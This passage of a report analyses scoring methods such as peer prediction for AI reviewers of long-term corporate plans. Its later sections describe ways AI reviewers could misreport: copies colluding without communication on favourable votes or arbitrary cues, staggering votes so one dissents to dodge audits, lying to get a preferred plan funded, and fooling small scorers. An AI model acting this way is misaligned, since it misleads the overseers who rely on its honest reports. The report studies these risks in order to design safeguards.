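The correlation of 0.92 is impressive, but it is the highest of ten results on that set of questions, and Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters. They also note that better models may be more consistent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the correlations for all ten rules.

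A forecaster that knows nothing can also satisfy several of the consistency rules perfectly by giving every event a 0.5 chance. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o mini to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts followed the chosen rules better but did not become reliably more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy may therefore disappear once a company trains or pays an adviser for consistency.

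### Known answers and older models

Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Nearly all experiments with language models instead use questions whose answers are already known, because researchers need those answers to check whether high scores go to good answers. But several models may have learned a known answer from books or websites, so honest models can agree on it. They can't have learned whether a new ten-year plan will work, so honest models may disagree about it, or agree because they share an assumption about what good plans look like.

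Most of the experiments also used models that are small or out of date. The test on Claude 4 Sonnet came closest to using a frontier model of its time. Qiu and colleagues scored answers from a model with 405 billion parameters, but the model they retrained had 8 billion. Chen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters. Paleka and colleagues used models from 2024.

Qiu and colleagues' results on weak scorers suggest that peer prediction could become more useful as models grow stronger. But the largest deceptive models in their tests of scorer size had 27 billion parameters, and nobody had trained those models to fool the scorer. A stronger model with information about the scoring method might learn to write false answers that greatly help a small scorer predict the other models' answers.

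## Judging AI strategic advice whose results arrive years later

If the company used AI systems to review the ten-year plan, it would avoid several problems with human panels. It could put the same question to many models, and to many copies of each, while keeping their answers hidden from one another. It could ask for a prediction before and after a model reads the plan, as Witkowski and Parkes's method requires, because a fresh copy hasn't seen the plan before. Players in the experiment with sweets drifted towards fixed answers over 20 or 30 rounds, but a copy with no memory of earlier rounds can't learn the others' usual answers unless the company trains it on its scores. A multi-task mechanism needs judgments of about 120 plans to tell careful reading from chance. Making them could take a person years, but a model could do it in an afternoon.

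### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems also forecast near-term events about as well as skilled people do. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters working for Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that the 0.26-point gap could easily be due to chance. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus defines this score as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A gap of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 22 per cent higher than the AI team did, and a gap of 0.26 points means 0.3 per cent higher. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually.

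Other comparisons had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions.

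*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) makes a different objection, that forecasting records show AI reviewers can judge the near future but leave open whether they can judge year ten. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some of its questions, and by August none of the 527 forecasters it had tested had demonstrably beaten that price. Reviewers of the ten-year plan will have no market price to look at, and Metaculus's questions resolve within a few months.

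### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

A panel of AI reviewers is better than a single reviewer only if its members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a set of 14,042 four-option questions answered by 71 models, pairs of models did so in 60 per cent of cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

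Using models from different developers helps only modestly to avoid shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first set, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so if a company switches to better reviewers, their remaining mistakes may be harder to detect by comparing reports.

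The main figure in a study with apparently similar findings for forecasts is misleading. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions, found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, and concluded that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise". But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two reviewers of the ten-year plan whose impressions are conditionally independent would have errors with a correlation of 0.75, because both are too low when the plan succeeds and too high when it fails, so 0.77 isn't evidence of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it counts only cases in which both models were wrong and could have been wrong in different ways.

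For example, in the automatic question-writing system described earlier, Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to decide how 1,499 questions had turned out, and consulted Claude Opus 4.5, a model from another developer, only when the three disagreed. The Gemini agents alone would not have declared any question invalid, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. Opus threw out all five questions that the system rejected. A human checker found three invalid questions in a sample of 100, and the system had caught only one of them.

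A shared blind spot changes what unanimous approval means. Suppose one plan in ten has some feature, such as a confident and very detailed timetable, that makes every AI reviewer like it whether or not it will succeed. The reviewers otherwise form their impressions independently, with the usual probabilities. The table shows the plan's chance of success after different sets of reports:

| Reports | If the reviewers are independent | If one plan in ten has the false cue |
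|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who likes the plan | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Ten reviewers, eight of whom like it | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Ten reviewers, all of whom like it | 99.99% | 66.3% |

Ten votes in favour of a plan are weaker evidence than one. Two dissenting votes make the plan safer to approve, because they show that it doesn't have a feature that persuades everyone.

The scoring methods don't penalize a mistake that all the reviewers share. If all ten reviewers like a bad plan, each gets −0.41 under basic peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, the highest score available. In a self-resolving market, later reviewers push the price towards 1, so the first reviewer earns as much as if the plan had succeeded.

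### Copies that don't need to communicate

Several copies of one model may make the same mistakes and may also arrive at the same strategy for raising their scores, even if the company isolates them from each other completely.

The proofs of honesty show that one reviewer can't expect to gain by lying while the others stay honest. But if the reviewers are copies of one AI, with the same instructions and the same way of thinking, each might reason that the others will probably decide as it does. Philosophers discuss this problem as a prisoner's dilemma played against one's twin.

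Suppose a copy dislikes the ten-year plan. If its peer is honest, the copy expects to score −0.68 for honesty and −0.81 for writing "favourable". But if both have decided to write "favourable" on everything, it expects −0.41. Assuming the peer is otherwise honest, the copy therefore expects to gain by lying if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the peer will make the same decision. With copies of one model, that chance could be much higher.

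Under a multi-task mechanism, the copies could raise their scores by all basing their judgments on any one feature that varies from plan to plan, as reviewers who go by length do. The feature could be as arbitrary as whether the title has an even number of letters. People would have to agree on such an odd rule beforehand, but copies of a model might all choose the same one without any agreement.

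A model would have to understand the scoring rule and aim to raise its score to do this deliberately. But training could produce the same result without that reasoning, by reinforcing whatever habits happened to lead to agreement.

The company can make coordination harder by giving each copy a reworded version of the plan with a different title and length, so that superficial features no longer match. It can also vary the instructions. In Bosse and colleagues' system, two copies with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while a third copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on at least 100. The different instructions therefore changed the judgments somewhat, but all three copies still trusted the same kinds of sources. Rewording the plan also can't hide features of its content, such as whether it involves a fashionable technology.

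### When one adviser sees further than the rest

A good adviser may notice something its peers miss. Whether reporting it lowers the adviser's score depends on what kind of mistake the peers are making.

Suppose a strong AI reviewer is certain that a plan will fail. If its peers are ordinary independent reviewers, about 30 per cent of them will like the plan anyway. The strong reviewer expects a score of −0.64 if it reports "unfavourable" and −0.89 if it reports "favourable", so basic peer prediction rewards honesty. But if the plan contains a flaw that looks like a strength, 80 per cent of its peers may like it. The strong reviewer then expects −0.82 if it reports "unfavourable" and −0.55 if it reports "favourable", so it scores better by lying. Honesty gives it the higher expected score only if it expects fewer than 54 per cent of its peers to like the plan.

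The Bayesian truth serum has the same weakness, even though it lets the reviewer predict what others will say. If 80 per cent of a large panel like the plan and the others make their usual predictions, "unfavourable" earns 0.91 points less than "favourable". The strong reviewer can get a perfect prediction score by correctly predicting the 80 per cent, whether it answers "favourable" or "unfavourable" itself.

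Qiu and colleagues give a reason for optimism about written answers, which is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A well-informed answer can therefore help a scorer predict the worse-informed ones. For example, a reviewer could write that the plan has a hidden flaw but that 80 per cent of reviewers will like it. If the scorer believes this, the reviewer expects to gain 0.14 points, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary favourable review. But the reviewer would expect to gain just as much by predicting the other reviews without mentioning the flaw.

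*Correlated Errors* found a simpler version of the penalty when one model's answers served as the standard for judging others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes they shared, and it underrated more accurate models because it couldn't credit their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Forecasts of AI progress show how scoring forecasters by their distance from the consensus could penalise the more accurate ones. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Under a penalty based on squared distance from the consensus, a forecaster who said 50 per cent would have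 received 0.20, and one who agreed with the consensus would have received zero. Scored against the outcome, the first would have a Brier penalty of 0.25 and the second one of 0.90.

A company can reduce this penalty by choosing a better reference panel. In Wilson's data, a team of the ten best AI systems scored almost the same as the professionals, while a team of all 274 was 12 points behind. A reviewer scored against the larger team would have more reason to copy bad forecasts. But the company can choose the best reviewers only by their records on resolved questions, and a reviewer that foresees something about year ten may have an ordinary record on questions about the next three months.

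### Few decisions, and unlike each other

To give a multi-task mechanism enough questions, AI reviewers could judge hundreds of old or invented plans. But how they judge routine plans would still be a poor guide to how they judge an unusual one.

Suppose reviewers write "favourable" about 55 per cent of routine plans. The ten-year plan is unusual, and 90 per cent of reviewers write "unfavourable" about anything unusual without considering its merits. One reviewer has read the plan carefully and likes it. If it writes "favourable", it has a 0.10 chance of matching a colleague on this plan and a 0.55 chance of matching one on a routine plan, so it expects to lose 0.45 points. If it writes "unfavourable", the chances are 0.90 and 0.45, so it expects to gain 0.45 points. The mechanism rewards the panel's reflex as if it were a well-informed judgment, because the panel's reports on routine plans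 show no sign of the reflex.

The company could include other unusual plans in the comparison. But unusual plans differ from each other too, and the company would have to decide which ones are similar before it knew what made them succeed or fail. It would also need enough of them to estimate how often reviewers reject unusual plans by habit.

### An adviser that cares what happens next

The honesty theorem that Qiu and colleagues rely on assumes that a model's only incentive is its score. But a model might also care whether the company funds the plan, for instance because the plan would give AI systems more work or authority, or because training gave the model a preference for ambitious projects.

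Suppose twelve AI reviewers judge the plan and the company funds it if at least seven like it. A reviewer that dislikes the plan loses 0.13 points by writing "favourable". Its vote changes the decision only if exactly six of the other eleven like the plan, and it estimates a 5.3 per cent chance of that. It will therefore write "favourable" if funding is worth more than about 2.5 points to it.

If the twelve reviewers are copies that all want the plan funded, they can get it funded without accepting lower scores. If every copy is honest, one that thinks the plan is bad expects only a 23 per cent chance of funding. If they all write "favourable", the company will certainly fund the plan, and each copy will score higher than it would have expected to by being honest.

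The company can estimate the size of a human reviewer's outside interest and offer to pay her more than that. It can less easily tell what a point is worth to an AI system. During training, a score changes the model's later behaviour whatever the model's preferences. When the company is using the model without training it, a score affects the model's answers only if the model cares about the score or the company later trains on it.

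A company could instead reduce what the reviewer gains from lying by hiding the real plan among 19 convincing decoys. A lie about any one plan would still lose the reviewer the same number of points, but would have only a one-in-twenty chance of affecting a real decision. The reviewer would have to value funding at about 50 points, instead of 2.5, to gain from lying. Decoys work against a model that wants this particular company to fund a plan, but they are less useful against one that always approves plans of a certain kind.

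### Scoring a recommendation

So far the reviewers have forecast whether a plan will succeed. An adviser also has to say which plan is best, and the rejected plans have no outcome to score.

Suppose a cautious plan has an 80% chance of success and is worth $10 million if it succeeds, while a bold plan has a 40% chance and is worth $50 million. The bold plan is worth more on average, at $20 million compared with $8 million. But if the company judges its adviser by how often its recommendations succeed, the adviser can expect a better score for recommending the cautious plan.

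Asking for a forecast of each plan avoids that mistake but creates another problem. An adviser that prefers the cautious plan can give it an honest forecast of 0.8 and give the bold plan a falsely low 0.1, so that the bold plan appears to be worth only $5 million. The company will then choose the cautious plan, and nobody will ever score the forecast for the bold one.

One solution is a lottery that gives the company's preferred plan a 95 per cent chance of being chosen and the other plan a 5 per cent chance. If the lottery picks the other plan, the company multiplies the adviser's score for that plan by 20. Lying about the bold plan then raises the adviser's expected Brier penalty by 0.05 × 20 × (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, as much as if the company always carried out that plan. With honest forecasts, the lottery costs the company an average of $600,000, because it picks the cautious plan 5 per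 cent of the time. A company might accept this for small, frequent decisions, but few boards would let a lottery choose their strategy for the next decade. The company would also have to wait for the outcome before scoring the adviser.

Alexander reports that, about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. Conditional forecasts also have the problem described earlier with mask mandates, since companies may adopt bold plans mainly when they are already doing well. As a possible remedy, Alexander describes an AI system that makes a separate forecast for every combination of background conditions and then changes only the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions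 have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for a model. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

The institute plans to study such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a game from the same position with one decision changed and see what would have happened under the rejected alternative. The results would apply to companies only if AI systems have the same trouble with cause and effect in the game as they do outside it.

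A forecaster can also be accurate about most plans but wrong about the ones that matter. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict which of 30 new technology ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. The best of three investors scored 0.45, while the combined ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19. But the managers' top five ventures raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful ones, while the investor's top five raised only 50 per cent as much. The ventures raised between $10 and about $482,000 each, so picking one or two exceptional ones mattered more than ordering the rest correctly.

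### A combined design

Each of the available remedies deals with a different weakness, so the company could combine them:

1. Nine AI reviewers, from as many developers as possible, read separately reworded versions of the plan. Each reports whether it likes the plan and forecasts whether an outside laboratory will reproduce the first result within two years.
2. A person also reviews the plan. The company scores each AI reviewer's opinion against the person's, using a multi-task mechanism, and never against another AI system's.
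3. If most of the AI reviewers like the plan, it may go to an expert, who spends months on it and reaches the right verdict 95 per cent of the time. The expert checks every plan that all nine like and a random tenth of the others.
4. After two years, the laboratory's result determines the reviewers' scores for their forecasts, and the company revises its estimate.

Imagine 10,000 plans, half of which will succeed. 500 of the bad plans and 500 of the good ones have a feature that makes every AI reviewer like them but doesn't affect the expert's judgment. Another 200 bad plans depend on a mistaken assumption about the distant future that everyone shares, including the expert. Good plans pass the laboratory test 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent, except that the plans with the shared assumption also pass 80 per cent of the time, because the mistake causes no problems until after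 the test.

| | Good plans | Ordinary bad plans | Bad plans that fool only AI reviewers | Bad plans that fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | 4,300 | 500 | 200 |
| Most AI reviewers like them | 4,912 | 425 | 500 | 200 |
| The expert doesn't reject them | 4,838 | 385 | 25 | 200 |
| They pass the laboratory test | 3,870 | 77 | 5 | 160 |

The AI panel removes nine-tenths of the ordinary bad plans at little cost, and raises the chance that an approved plan is good from 50 to 81 per cent. The expert removes nearly all the plans that fool only AI reviewers and raises that chance to 89 per cent, but has to read about 22 per cent of all plans. A successful laboratory test raises it to 94 per cent. Two-thirds of the remaining bad plans fool everyone, and no part of the design does much to remove them.

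Plans that fail the laboratory test still have a 72 per cent chance of success, because so many good plans reached this stage. The company therefore shouldn't cancel every plan that fails. The test is more useful for revising the estimated chance of success and deciding how much more to spend.

Checking unanimous approvals also shows the company whether its reviewers are independent. If they were, nearly all the plans that all nine liked would be good, and the expert would mistakenly reject about 5 per cent of them. In this example, the expert rejects 29 per cent. Twenty checks would produce about six rejections on average instead of one, so the company would know that its reviewers shared a blind spot long before any plan's results arrived.

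The human reviewer mainly serves as a different kind of reference for scoring the AI reviewers. As with random checks, an AI reviewer going by a cue that doesn't affect the person earns nothing on average, while one that reads carefully earns 0.125 points if the person is as perceptive as an ordinary reviewer. In the Kickstarter study, people's rankings differed from the models', with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models, but the investors were also much less accurate. If the human reviewer likes 60 per cent of good plans and 50 per cent of bad ones, careful reading earns only 0.025 points, and the company needs far more plans to tell a careful AI reviewer from a careless one.

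Reviewers could defeat part of the design by coordinating to get a plan funded. If eight approve a bad plan and one objects, the plan avoids the check on unanimous approvals, and the chance that the expert will stop it falls from 95 to 9.5 per cent. Copies of one model could do this without communicating if their instructions gave them different numbers, for example if number nine always objected. The company should therefore keep the rule for choosing checks secret, and check a larger share of plans at random if it suspects coordination.

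### Testing the methods on past decisions

Researchers could test the methods without waiting ten years by giving AI reviewers old plans whose outcomes the researchers know but that are not in the models' training data. No published study appears to have scored AI reviewers of such plans against each other and compared the scores with the plans' results, though much of what such a study would need already exists.

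The main difficulty is that leading models have been trained on text about past events. *Hindcast* (2026) gives the example of a model that names Argentina as the winner of the 2022 World Cup with near-certainty because its training data includes reports written after the tournament. *HindsightBench* (2026), which audits 15 models for this problem, cites a finding that models keep their advantage even when companies' names are removed.

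Such memories would make peer prediction look better than it is. Suppose each reviewer remembers the outcomes of a fifth of the plans and judges the rest as usual. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, the average reward for honesty then rises from 0.125 to 0.18, even if different reviewers remember different plans. None of this gain would carry over to a new plan.

Researchers have tried to control what models know. *Hindcast* asks models about resolved questions while letting them search only a fixed archive of Reddit posts from before the forecast date. This doesn't control what a model learned in training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, trained two models to reason only from information available before a given date. This reduced the measured rate of leakage from 2–13 per cent to 0.6–3.7 per cent, but a model may still be influenced by something it remembers and doesn't mention.

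A safer choice is a model whose training data really do end before the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several others:

| Models | Training data end in |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 |
| Ranke-4B (4 billion parameters) | Various years from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM (7.24 billion parameters) | 1913 |

A version of ChronoGPT trained on data up to 2013 could judge a ten-year plan from 2014 whose results are now known. The cutoffs seem to keep out knowledge of later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that TypewriterLM and similar models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model assigned about the same probability to descriptions of events from every period.

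These models are small, which *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) treats as their main limitation, so a failure might show only that the reviewers understood too little about business. But Qiu and colleagues detected deception among models with as few as 2 billion parameters, using even smaller scorers, so Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM are large enough for a similar experiment. The two models also come from different research teams, although they were probably trained on many of the same old books and newspapers.

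To run such a test, researchers could ask several period models to judge old plans using only the documents available at the time. They would score these reviewers under each method and check whether the highest-scoring ones were right more often than a simple majority. They would then instruct some reviewers to favour a certain kind of plan, and give others a false cue, to see whether the scores fall. Suppose a method judges 75 per cent of plans correctly, a majority vote judges 70 per cent correctly, and only one of the two is correct on 15 per cent of plans. The test would then need about 240 plans for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

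Choosing those plans would be difficult because archives preserve famous successes and disasters better than ordinary disappointments. They also contain results only for plans that somebody adopted, so the test would check forecasts better than recommendations.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested whether research questions found in astronomy papers published before 2020 were answered by later research. Because GPT-4.1 might have learned the answers in training, the study also used a simple program, with no language model, to find pairs of older abstracts that disagreed about the same object. Those disagreements alone gave some evidence of foresight, which can't have come from a model's memory. A test of strategic advice could include a similar baseline, such as a formula based on a plan's budget and the company's past results.

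Testing leading models on recent events instead is becoming harder. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the time between the end of a model's training data and its replacement by a newer model is shrinking. This leaves fewer questions to test them on, and most of those are short-range.

The Kickstarter study avoided the memory problem by asking about ventures that were still raising money. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. Csaszar and colleagues found that combining all the models, or all the models and people, gave a worse ranking than that model alone. This fits the worry that a consensus penalises the best judge, but a company wouldn't have known beforehand which judge was best. The models' order of accuracy in a second sample of 26 ventures correlated only moderately (0.54) with their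 order in the first.

Because Csaszar and colleagues published all the predictions before the results were known, researchers could calculate peer prediction scores from them and compare those scores with accuracy. The published correlations show that predictions from most versions of GPT-5 were close to each other, and these versions were accurate. Predictions from the smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, were less correlated with the rest and much less accurate, so scoring the versions against each other would probably have identified the weakest. But five of the models were versions of GPT-5, so scoring each model against all the others would also have rewarded these five for belonging to the largest family. A fair test would score each model only against models from other developers.
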